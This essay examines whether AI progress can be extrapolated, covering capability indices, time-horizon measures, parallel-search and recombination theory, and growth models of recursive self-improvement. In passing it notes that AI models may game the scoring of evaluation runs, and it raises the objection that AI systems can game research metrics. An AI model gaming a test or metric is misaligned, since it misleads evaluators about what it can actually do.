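# Can the pace of AI progress be extrapolated from recent breakthroughs?

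## What is being claimed, and how the pace of progress is measured

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what future AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments, investors and AI laboratories all plan around such estimates, which differ by decades. Much of the disagreement is about pace. In the past few years, AI systems have begun to write working software, solve hard mathematics problems and do some of the work of AI research. Many people extrapolate from the speed of these advances, meaning that they forecast by extending a pattern fitted to past data. Sceptics reply that confident predictions about AI have a long record of failure, and that a few years of fast progress are weak evidence about the next ten.

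### How a new model comes to be

Most of the systems in question are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous quantities of text and then from practice on tasks. Work on a new model starts with ideas for changing, for example, the network's design, the data, or the way the model practises. Researchers first try these ideas on small models, which take so little computation that a laboratory can train many at once. They then try the ideas that help on larger models, because a gain at small scale may shrink or vanish at a larger one. The ideas that still help go into one large training run, and people test the resulting model. Experiment compute is the computation used to try ideas, and training compute is the computation used to train the final model. A method that reaches the same capability with less computation counts as algorithmic progress.

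Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described a version of this process involving very few people. Fortune (2026) reports that his "autoresearch" system has a single AI agent (a model that acts in steps, using tools) improve a piece of code along a single path. He imagines a next stage in which a swarm of agents tune small models together and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger scales, with humans contributing only if they wish.

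Testing a finished model is harder to speed up. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each model six times on every task in its suite, for a total of about 1,000 runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, those runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and people have to review runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring.

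### The argument and the sceptic's reply

In steps, the case for a continued fast pace goes like this:

1. Recent breakthroughs in AI came quickly.
2. They came quickly because laboratories run many experiments in parallel and can combine the methods that work.
3. Those causes will persist or grow.
4. So the pace of progress will hold or rise.

Arguing that the pace of AI progress will hold requires showing only that its causes will persist, while arguing that the pace will rise requires showing that those causes will grow. They might grow because progress itself strengthens them, as would happen if AI systems improved their successors with little or no human work (recursive self-improvement).

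The argument assumes that running many experiments in parallel caused the rapid progress. If progress was quick mainly because companies paid for larger training runs, as it might have been, the number of parallel experiments matters much less. Even if the experiments were the cause, continuing them would not guarantee the same pace. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, treats the outcome of recursive self-improvement as depending on three things: how quickly ideas get harder to find, how strongly progress responds to more research input, and how quickly new technology raises the limit on useful parallel work. A laboratory could double its experiments every year and still make slower progress if good ideas became scarce fast enough.

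The sceptic's argument has steps too:

1. People have predicted many times that human-level AI was near, and the dates passed without it.
2. Those predictions also leaned on results that looked impressive at the time.
3. Today's forecasts resemble the old ones in the respects that made them fail.
4. So the recent run of results says little about the years ahead.

This argument depends almost entirely on the resemblance between old and new forecasts. The failure of an old forecast based on a few demonstrations is only weak evidence against a new one based on years of measurements, though the new one may also be wrong. The two arguments also differ in subject, since one is about the pace of progress and the other is about when human-level AI will arrive. Someone can consistently believe that AI will keep improving at its present rate and that human-level AI is a long way off. The sceptic concludes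 that the evidence is weak, which does not imply that progress will slow.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Public trend data can show whether breakthroughs came quickly and whether they have been coming faster, but not why. Theory can establish whether parallel search and combining methods could have an effect of the right size, and experiments can measure how much faster people or automated systems complete research tasks in controlled conditions. An assessment from inside a laboratory comes closest to testing the causal premise, because it can compare changes in the researchers' tools with changes in their output. Judging whether the causes will persist depends largely on theory, supplemented by studies of how long fitted trends have lasted. The record of past predictions tests the sceptic's first step directly, but it tests the resemblance step only if someone compares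 how the forecasters reached their answers. Forecasting panels don't test any of the steps. They collect informed people's overall judgements, which become evidence about the forecasters once they can be scored against events.

### Extending a trend and consulting a reference class

The two arguments rely on two ways of forecasting. A forecaster can extend a trend by fitting a line or curve to a series of measurements and reading off a later point. Or the forecaster can consult a reference class by setting aside the details of the case, collecting past cases of the same general kind, and finding the base rate, which is how often those cases turned out a given way.

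Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of AI capability has risen by 12 points in each of the last four years. Extending the trend predicts a rise of another 12 points next year. Now suppose a historian collects 40 technologies that improved steadily for four years and finds that 30 of them continued to do so for a fifth, a base rate of 75%. Another historian collects 40 old forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed and finds that none came true. These results are arithmetically consistent. The fitted line gives next year's value if the causes of the trend continue, the base rate gives the chance that they will, and the old forecasts show how well people predict a distant milestone. The disagreement is over which set of cases the present belongs to, which no formula can settle.

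Both methods have a known weak point. Trend extrapolation assumes continuity, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out in a survey for the think tank RAND, so it cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau. They add that such methods have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, with Moore's law (the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip) as their example. They also call human-level general AI unprecedented, which limits the value of historical analogies and so makes any reference class doubtful. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, with researchers directing and checking, and it is a better map of the field than a source of new evidence.)

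Extrapolation can also produce slow forecasts. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, extended their answers, and got a century or longer. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) uses this and similar cases to argue that extrapolation tends to be too cautious. Erdil proposes reasoning instead from the difficulty of a task, based on how much computation the human brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how hard it is to tell success from failure. He grants that extending a trend is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but thinks it goes wrong for tasks that current systems cannot do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, had no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation.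 These are selected examples, not a count of hits and misses, but they show that a forecaster can extend an index correctly and still miss important abilities that the index never included.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The rate of progress is the rise in capability over a given time, and progress accelerates when that rate increases. If a capability index goes from 100 to 110 to 120 in three successive years, it rises by 10 points each time, so the rate is steady. If it goes from 100 to 110 to 125, it rises by 10 points and then by 15, so progress has accelerated. A record score alone does not show acceleration, because a steady upward trend also sets a new record every year.

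Acceleration is also much the hardest of the three to measure. The rate is a difference between two readings, and acceleration is a difference between two rates:

$$(125 - 110) - (110 - 100) = 5.$$

Both yearly rates use the middle reading, so its error counts twice in the acceleration. If each reading can be off by 2 points, the rate over one year can be off by 4 and the acceleration by 8, more than the 5 points the series seemed to show. A longer series reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

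### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a score at the end. A single benchmark covers a short stretch of road. Early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%, and at either end it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a weaker one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The core is one equation:

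$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope that determines how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the table of scores. If two models were never tested on the same benchmark, they can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

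Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty but different slopes. To climb from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 ECI points on the benchmark with the shallow slope and about 13 on the steep one. The same improvement in a model can therefore look gradual on one benchmark and sudden on the other. The current index uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and includes only models with at least four scores in the informative middle of the scoring range. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

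Since the anchors are arbitrary, an ECI of 150 means nothing by itself, and it is not "15% more" than 130. Differences between scores are meant to be meaningful, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the S-shaped curve $\sigma$, which the method applies to every benchmark. A different curve would keep the models in much the same order but space them somewhat differently. The method also gives each model a single number, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability has more than one dimension. In their data, Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

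Ho and colleagues tested whether such an index can reveal acceleration. They generated artificial scores with a known history, fitted two straight lines with a break between them, and flagged an acceleration when the later line was sufficiently steeper. With moderate noise, the procedure detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. On artificial data with no acceleration, it still flagged one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, which seems about right given the false alarms.

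### The time horizon

The other widely used measure takes its unit from human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, with lengths from 1 second to 30 hours of human work. Picking out a shell script in a list of four files takes a person about 3 seconds, for instance, and speeding up a financial program with specialised code takes about 8 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For 21 tasks without such timings they used researchers' estimates. Then they ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted, for each model,

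$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The equation is a close relative of Epoch AI's. The chief difference is where difficulty comes from: human working time here, and the models' own scores in the ECI.

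A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. The model usually finishes much faster. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do half of all two-hour jobs, because the test tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and the human times are those of capable people new to the project. On some of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

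Overestimating how long tasks take people mostly affects the level of the time horizons. If every human time is too long by a factor of ten, every horizon is too, but the doubling time is unchanged. Errors that become proportionally larger as tasks get longer do change the doubling time. Most of the longer tasks lack human timings, and METR (2026) reports a colleague's warning that systematically misjudging their length could distort estimates of acceleration. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, which changed the slope of the trend as well as its level.

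### Why acceleration depends on the scale

Take an invented family of models whose index rises by 12 points a year while their time horizon doubles every year.

| Year | Index | Gain in points | Horizon in hours | Gain in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 112 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 124 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 136 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The same models can appear to show steady progress, acceleration or a slowdown, depending on the measure. Their scores on the index $C$ rise in a straight line, the hours $h$ curve sharply upwards, and the index's percentage growth falls from 12% to 10.7% to 9.7%. The percentages can be disregarded because the index has no true zero. Choosing between points and hours is harder because both are legitimate scales. They are related by $h = 2^{(C-100)/12}$, so equal steps in $C$ multiply $h$ by equal factors.

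The real measures are related in the same way. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fits the relation between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, and when the ECI launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before testing for acceleration. A horizon that doubles every year then counts as progressing at a constant rate, and acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. For the ECI, acceleration means that the number of points gained per year increases.

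Even on a logarithmic scale, growth in the time horizon could speed up while models acquire new skills at the same rate as before. A system that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even if the last improvement it needed was an ordinary one. METR considers this a good argument that the horizon will at some point grow faster than any exponential.

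## Theory of parallel search and of combining methods

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI systems have lately done best. Many results in both fields are within reach of anyone who keeps trying for long enough and can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. AI systems are very good at both, he thinks, and a company can run a great many of them. In a passage that Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, quotes from later in the essay, Patel puts today's systems at about ten times human working speed. Since they also work through nights and weekends, he expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much per week as a person. (A week has 168 hours, so against a 40-hour working week the figure comes to 42.)

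Patel's main evidence is mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians chose in 2000 as among the hardest in their field. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI systems prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that AI laboratories hardly need them to do either. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so they value a proof less if it adds none, but a laboratory will adopt a training method that works even if nobody can explain why.

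He also offers an example from AI, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a way to pass information across long stretches of text and to train in parallel. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have combined these ideas two years before the 2017 paper that did. He may be right, but in hindsight we overlook the thousands of other combinations that looked equally promising in 2015 and produced nothing useful.

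All of this requires a way to tell a good result from a bad one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers Cindy Wu's objection that defining a measure AI systems can't game is most of the work. He replies that some good measures already exist. In pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, researchers can check its error on text it has never seen. He also suggests other measures, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. The reply is convincing for pre-training and less so for qualities like judgement, which have no agreed measure. The next question is how much a laboratory that does have a measure it trusts gains by running more experiments.

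### The best of many trials

The simplest model treats every experiment as a random draw, and the laboratory keeps only the best one. What it gains from more draws depends on the distribution of results. In a normal distribution, the bell curve, very good results are extremely rare: about 1 in 44 lies more than two standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average, and about 1 in 30,000 more than four. An exponential distribution has more of them. A Pareto distribution has far more, and its upper end follows

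$$\Pr(\text{result} > x) = x^{-\beta},$$

where a smaller index $\beta$ means more extreme results. When $\beta = 2$, doubling the bar cuts the share of results that clear it to a quarter. The expected best result is then:

| Experiments | Normal (standard deviations above average) | Exponential (multiples of the average) | Pareto, index 2 (multiples of the minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
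| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 177 |

The columns use different units, so values are comparable only within a column. Going from 100 experiments to 10,000 raises the best result by about half if results follow a normal distribution, and tenfold if they follow the Pareto distribution.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) proves a theorem that explains the table. After $K$ draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution, because every draw is equally likely to be the best. A laboratory that has run 10,000 experiments therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting a new record on the next, whether its results follow a normal or a Pareto distribution.

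The distributions differ in how much a new record adds. With normal results, a new record beats the old one by about a third of a standard deviation after 100 trials and by about a quarter after 10,000. With exponential results the margin is the same at every stage. With a Pareto index of 2, each new record is on average twice the old one. Writing $Z_K$ for the best of $K$ draws, the theorem gives

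$$Z_K \propto K^{1/\beta} \ \text{(Pareto)}, \qquad Z_K \propto \log K \ \text{(exponential)}.$$

In 1997 Samuel Kortum used this model to explain economic growth, treating research as drawing ideas and productivity as the best idea found so far. In Jones's account, if the number of draws grows exponentially at rate $g$ and the upper tail is Pareto, productivity grows at rate $g/\beta$. If draws increase by 20% a year and $\beta$ is 2, productivity increases by about 10% a year indefinitely. If the tail is exponential, the same growth in research adds only a fixed amount to productivity each year, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. An economy or a laboratory that keeps expanding its research at the same pace could therefore get either result, depending on the few best ideas in the distribution, about which it has the least data. Jones finds it slightly uncomfortable to assume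 a Pareto tail just because growth requires one, and nobody has a better reason to assume one for AI experiments.

### When experiments repeat each other

The table generously assumes that every experiment is independent of the others. Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas and researchers choose among them at random. After 1,000 choices they will have tried about 632 different ideas, and after 2,000 choices about 865, so doubling the work covers only 37% more ideas. Jones allowed for such duplication in an earlier growth model (1995) by letting research output rise with the number of researchers raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many researchers.

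A shared list of what everyone has tried would prevent exact repeats, and automated researchers should find it easier than people to maintain one and read all of it. But researchers could still have similar ideas. If the results of normally distributed experiments have a correlation of 0.5, because many of the ideas come from the same hunch, the expected best of 10,000 falls from 3.85 standard deviations above the mean to 2.72, which fewer than 200 independent experiments would match. Copies of one model have the same training and probably share many hunches. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* describes research from NTT Research and Harvard in which teams of different models with complementary strengths beat teams built from a single model.

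Noise also reduces the gains from a large search, because results from small models only roughly predict how well an idea will work at full size. If the error in those predictions is as large as the real differences between ideas, the winner of 1,000 trials will appear to be 4.6 standard deviations better than average but actually be 2.3 better. The more candidates a laboratory compares, the more luck inflates the apparent winner's result. Retesting the best few would correct much of this, but it would require more experiments.

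### Trials that have to wait for each other

So far, all the experiments could have run at the same time. But research usually goes in rounds, and what people learn in one round determines what they try in the next.

If a laboratory runs 100 experiments at once, it can expect its best result to be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If it instead runs ten rounds of ten, starting each round from the last winner, it can expect ten gains of 1.54, or 15.4 in total, provided that the gains add up and good ideas don't become scarcer. Working in rounds gets about six times as far with the same number of experiments, but takes ten times as long. If the laboratory had enough chips to run 1,000 experiments in each of the ten rounds, it could expect a total gain of 32.4, a little over twice as much from a hundred times as many experiments.

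On these assumptions, the rate of progress depends much more on how long a round takes than on how many trials run in parallel. Halving the length of a round doubles the rate, and a hundredfold increase in parallel trials roughly doubles it too. A constant number of parallel trials gives a constant rate. If the number grows tenfold every round, from 10 to 10,000, the gain per round rises from 1.54 to 2.51, 3.24 and 3.85, so progress accelerates, but by less each time.

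Patel's claim about speed is therefore more important to his case than his claim about numbers. But it applies only to thinking and writing code, and training a model still takes as long as the chips need. If a round takes a week of design and a week of training, researchers who work ten times as fast shorten it from 2 weeks to 1.1, making the laboratory 1.8 times as fast. Infinitely fast researchers would make it twice as fast. Faster researchers might also find ways to learn the same thing from shorter training runs, which would help more.

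### Combining methods

Keeping only the best result leaves out the other half of Patel's argument, that ideas can be joined. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of economic growth on this, comparing research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates its plant varieties. A successful cross becomes a new variety and can itself take part in the next crosses. With $n$ methods there are

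$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so 20 methods give 190 pairs and 40 give 780. If every pair yielded a new idea, growth would soon become explosive. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an explainer of Weitzman's model, works through a case in which the number of ideas grows roughly exponentially for five periods, and from the sixth each new batch dwarfs everything before it. Anyone who had fitted an exponential to the first five periods would have been badly wrong about the sixth.

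In practice, someone has to test which pairs are useful. Jones relates that when Paul Romer presented similar calculations at an early seminar, fellow economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream". Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is our capacity to process an abundance of potential ideas into usable form. A laboratory that can test 200 pairs a month needs less than a month to test every pair of 20 methods, about four months for 40 methods, and nearly sixteen months for 80. If it wants to try combinations of any size, 20 methods already allow more than a million.

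Jones combines Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. He supposes that the economy evaluates every recipe it can make from $N$ ingredients, so the number of recipes is $K = 2^N$. With an exponential tail, the best recipe improves in proportion to $\log K$, which is now proportional to $N$, so productivity grows as fast as the number of ingredients does, even without a Pareto tail. This would support the case for acceleration only if the economy could keep evaluating every recipe, and each new ingredient doubles their number. A laboratory that had tested every combination of 20 methods would need about a million more experiments to test every combination of 21.

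Mathematics may be a poor preview of AI research in this respect. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, so a mathematical search can succeed even if it makes an enormous number of bad guesses. To check a new combination of training methods, a laboratory has to train a model, and a large one if the effect appears only at large scale. The success of AI in mathematics shows that models can connect distant ideas, but checking those ideas, the step that Weitzman thought would limit growth, takes unusually little computation in mathematics.

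An automated researcher could still help a great deal by choosing better pairs to test. If it has read everything and can discard nine pairs in ten without losing the good ones, the laboratory's testing capacity in effect grows tenfold. A better researcher also improves plain search by raising the average quality of ideas. An increase of one standard deviation, with the same spread, lifts the expected best of 10 from 1.54 to 2.54, slightly more than the laboratory would get from running 100 experiments at the old quality.

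### Stacking small gains

A laboratory doesn't have to choose a single winner. If several methods each improve a model, it can use them all. Ten methods that each make training 5% more efficient multiply to

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63,$$

a gain of 63%. If each keeps only half its effect in the company of the others, the result is $1.025^{10} \approx 1.28$. Methods lose part of their effect when they fix the same problem. One method might remove bad documents from the training data while another teaches the model to give them less weight, and whichever comes second has little left to do. Methods can also help each other, as attention and the rest of the transformer did.

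When improvements stack, the returns to parallel search need not flatten as they do in the table of best results. Suppose one experiment in twenty finds a 5% improvement that stacks fully. Then 200 experiments yield about ten improvements and multiply efficiency by 1.63, while 400 yield about twenty and multiply it by 2.65. Each further batch of 200 multiplies efficiency by the same factor. I think this is the strongest theoretical support for Patel's position, and it requires neither a Pareto tail nor a single brilliant idea. It does require a large supply of improvements that don't overlap, and a search that finds the easy ones first will presumably find fewer as it goes on.

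There is some evidence that AI progress works in this way. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), attributes most of the improvement in training efficiency to the cumulative effect of many incremental changes, and less of it to breakthroughs like the transformer. Its conservative estimate is that efficiency improves about threefold a year. To achieve that, a laboratory would need about 23 independent gains of 5% each year, or about 45 if each kept half its effect. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data explained more of the progress in pre-training. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, which Patel regards as ordinary work for a machine-learning researcher. Both findings cover only the changes that people adopted,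 so they don't show how many experiments it took to find those changes.

### Naam's objections to swarms

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts much of this. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he expects superhuman AI in fields such as formal mathematics, where a machine can generate unlimited practice and check its own answers. He doubts that large numbers of agents help much with anything harder. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that more agents help a group get through many problems faster but do much less for its ability to solve difficult ones. He classifies returns by how quickly they diminish. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling it takes 4 times as many agents, and at a power of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same small gain, and with sub-logarithmic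 returns even that gain shrinks.

These classes correspond to the tails in Kortum's model. A Pareto tail with index 2 gives power-law returns with an exponent of 0.5, an exponential tail gives logarithmic returns, and a normal tail gives sub-logarithmic returns. Naam reads the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents as showing logarithmic returns or worse. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume much higher returns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6. Whether such returns could sustain a feedback loop also depends on how fast improvements get harder to find.

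He also points to OpenAI's own figures. The company's use of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) rose 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. I'm not sure this gap measures what Naam needs for his argument. Agents use tokens for many things besides launching experiments, and the number of experiments depends on how many chips each researcher gets. Agents could also have improved the experiments without increasing their number. The figures do support Weitzman's point, since a large increase in cheap AI thinking produced only a modest increase in tests.

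Adding agents can also make a group perform worse. In the NTT Research and Harvard work, agents played a game in which each saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Bug.hr's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses. But the game requires consensus, while a laboratory searching for a better training method can let its agents disagree and test their ideas by experiment.

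Defenders of swarms can reply that Naam's curves describe agents that nobody had taught to cooperate. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to pursue goals together. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, had expected that people would have to design organisations for agents with great care. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he writes that he was wrong and that AI systems can learn to organise work themselves. If so, returns measured on older systems may understate the returns from newer ones. That is a reason to measure again, but it isn't yet evidence of better returns. Nor is OpenAI's run on the Millennium problem, which used around 10,000 agents over 88 hours, because we don't know what 1,000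 agents would have achieved in the same time.

A better reply is that Naam concedes more agents add speed, and the pace of progress is a question of speed. If AI research advances mostly by stacking modest improvements, a swarm of agents that finds forty of them in the time people take to find ten will raise the rate of progress, even if it never solves a problem those people couldn't. Naam's answer is that runaway self-improvement probably needs conceptual breakthroughs, which parallel agents have not shown they can produce. He may well be right, but progress could still become several times faster without runaway self-improvement, as long as the swarm has enough chips to test its ideas and finds enough improvements that still help when combined.

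### What a laboratory would have to measure

A laboratory that keeps a full log of its experiments, including the failures, can measure most of the quantities in this theory. From 10,000 logged results, an analyst could draw many random groups of 10 and of 1,000 and compare the average best result for each group size. If that result is about twice as far above the overall average in the larger groups, the tail looks like that of a normal distribution. If it is about fifteen times as far above, the tail looks like that of a Pareto distribution with an index of 2. Before making this comparison, the analyst should rerun the top-scoring experiments to remove those that were lucky. Even then, the log is weak evidence about what the hundred-thousandth experiment would find.

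Another test is how often improvements are adopted and how large they are. Jones notes that in Kortum's model, valuable new ideas should arrive at a constant rate even as research effort grows, because each one is large. In Jones's own combinatorial model, the ideas are small and must arrive in growing numbers. He takes the long rise in patents and academic publications as support for his model, though both counts also depend on what inventors and academics are rewarded for. A laboratory could run the same test on its records of what it changed in each AI model and how much each change helped.

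Overlap is easier to test. With ten methods, a laboratory can train one model with none of them, ten models with one method each, and one model with all ten. These 12 runs, instead of the 1,024 needed to test every combination, would show whether the combined gain is 1.63 or 1.28. The laboratory would need to repeat the test at a larger scale, since methods that combine well in small models may not in large ones.

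The effect of the number of experiments is the hardest to isolate, because laboratories have been getting more chips, better models and more staff at the same time. They could estimate it by giving similar teams the same AI tools but different numbers of chips for a few months, then comparing how much each team improved the same model.

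## Theory of the feedback loop: when AI-run research speeds up or slows down

The theory of parallel search takes the number and quality of researchers as given. But if AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI also gives the laboratory more or better researchers, so progress feeds back into itself. In Noahpinion, Smith reduces the debate about this loop to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Economists weigh the two effects with a formula, and much of the disagreement comes from the numbers people put into it.

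### The growth law

Let $A$ stand for software efficiency. If a new method halves the computation it takes to reach a given capability, $A$ doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, which means that $A$ grew about 2.5-fold a year. Let $R$ stand for research input, the amount of research going on at a given time. Then

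$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where the left side is the growth rate of $A$ and $c$ is a constant.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to research input. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the research input raises the growth rate by 52%. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth rate by 29% if research input stays the same.

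As long as people do the research, a laboratory has to keep hiring to maintain its rate of progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) documents this pattern outside AI. In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, the same rate of progress took more and more research labour.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$ and

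$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, exceed 1. Each doubling of $A$ then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a first doubling that takes one year, two nearby values of $\beta$ give:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
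| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Time for three doublings | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |

In the left column, infinitely many doublings would fit into 15 years, a pattern mathematicians call hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions typically slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. An observer could hardly tell the columns apart during the first three doublings, even without noise or randomly timed breakthroughs.

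$r$ determines whether growth speeds up, and $\lambda - \beta$ determines how abruptly. In the left column, the growth rate rises tenfold only after 33 doublings, which together take about 13 times as long as the first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) projects a much faster rise, with the pace increasing tenfold within about 1.5 years if $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. With $\lambda = 0.6$, that would require a first doubling in about six weeks if $r = 1.2$, or three and a half months if $r = 1.9$. Full automation might make such a fast first doubling possible, since the paper estimates that a single developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands.

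### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody observes $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly. But when software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two exponents have to balance, and it follows that

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } R}.$$

An analyst can therefore divide the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides 0.92 by 0.86, logarithmic rates equivalent to growth of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year, and gets 1.07. He measures research input by the number of staff at frontier laboratories. His efficiency figure pools four estimates, the main one being how quickly the computation needed to run a model with a given score on graduate-level science questions has fallen.

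Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation, use the efficiency of training instead. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare how fast software improved in several fields with how fast research effort grew, and conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden use data on computer vision and go on to simulate the size and speed of the explosion, which also depend on the initial speed-up and on how far software is from its physical limits. Other estimates come from Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), who studied computer chess, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who studied language models and computer vision. Tadepalli collects them all:

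| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 |

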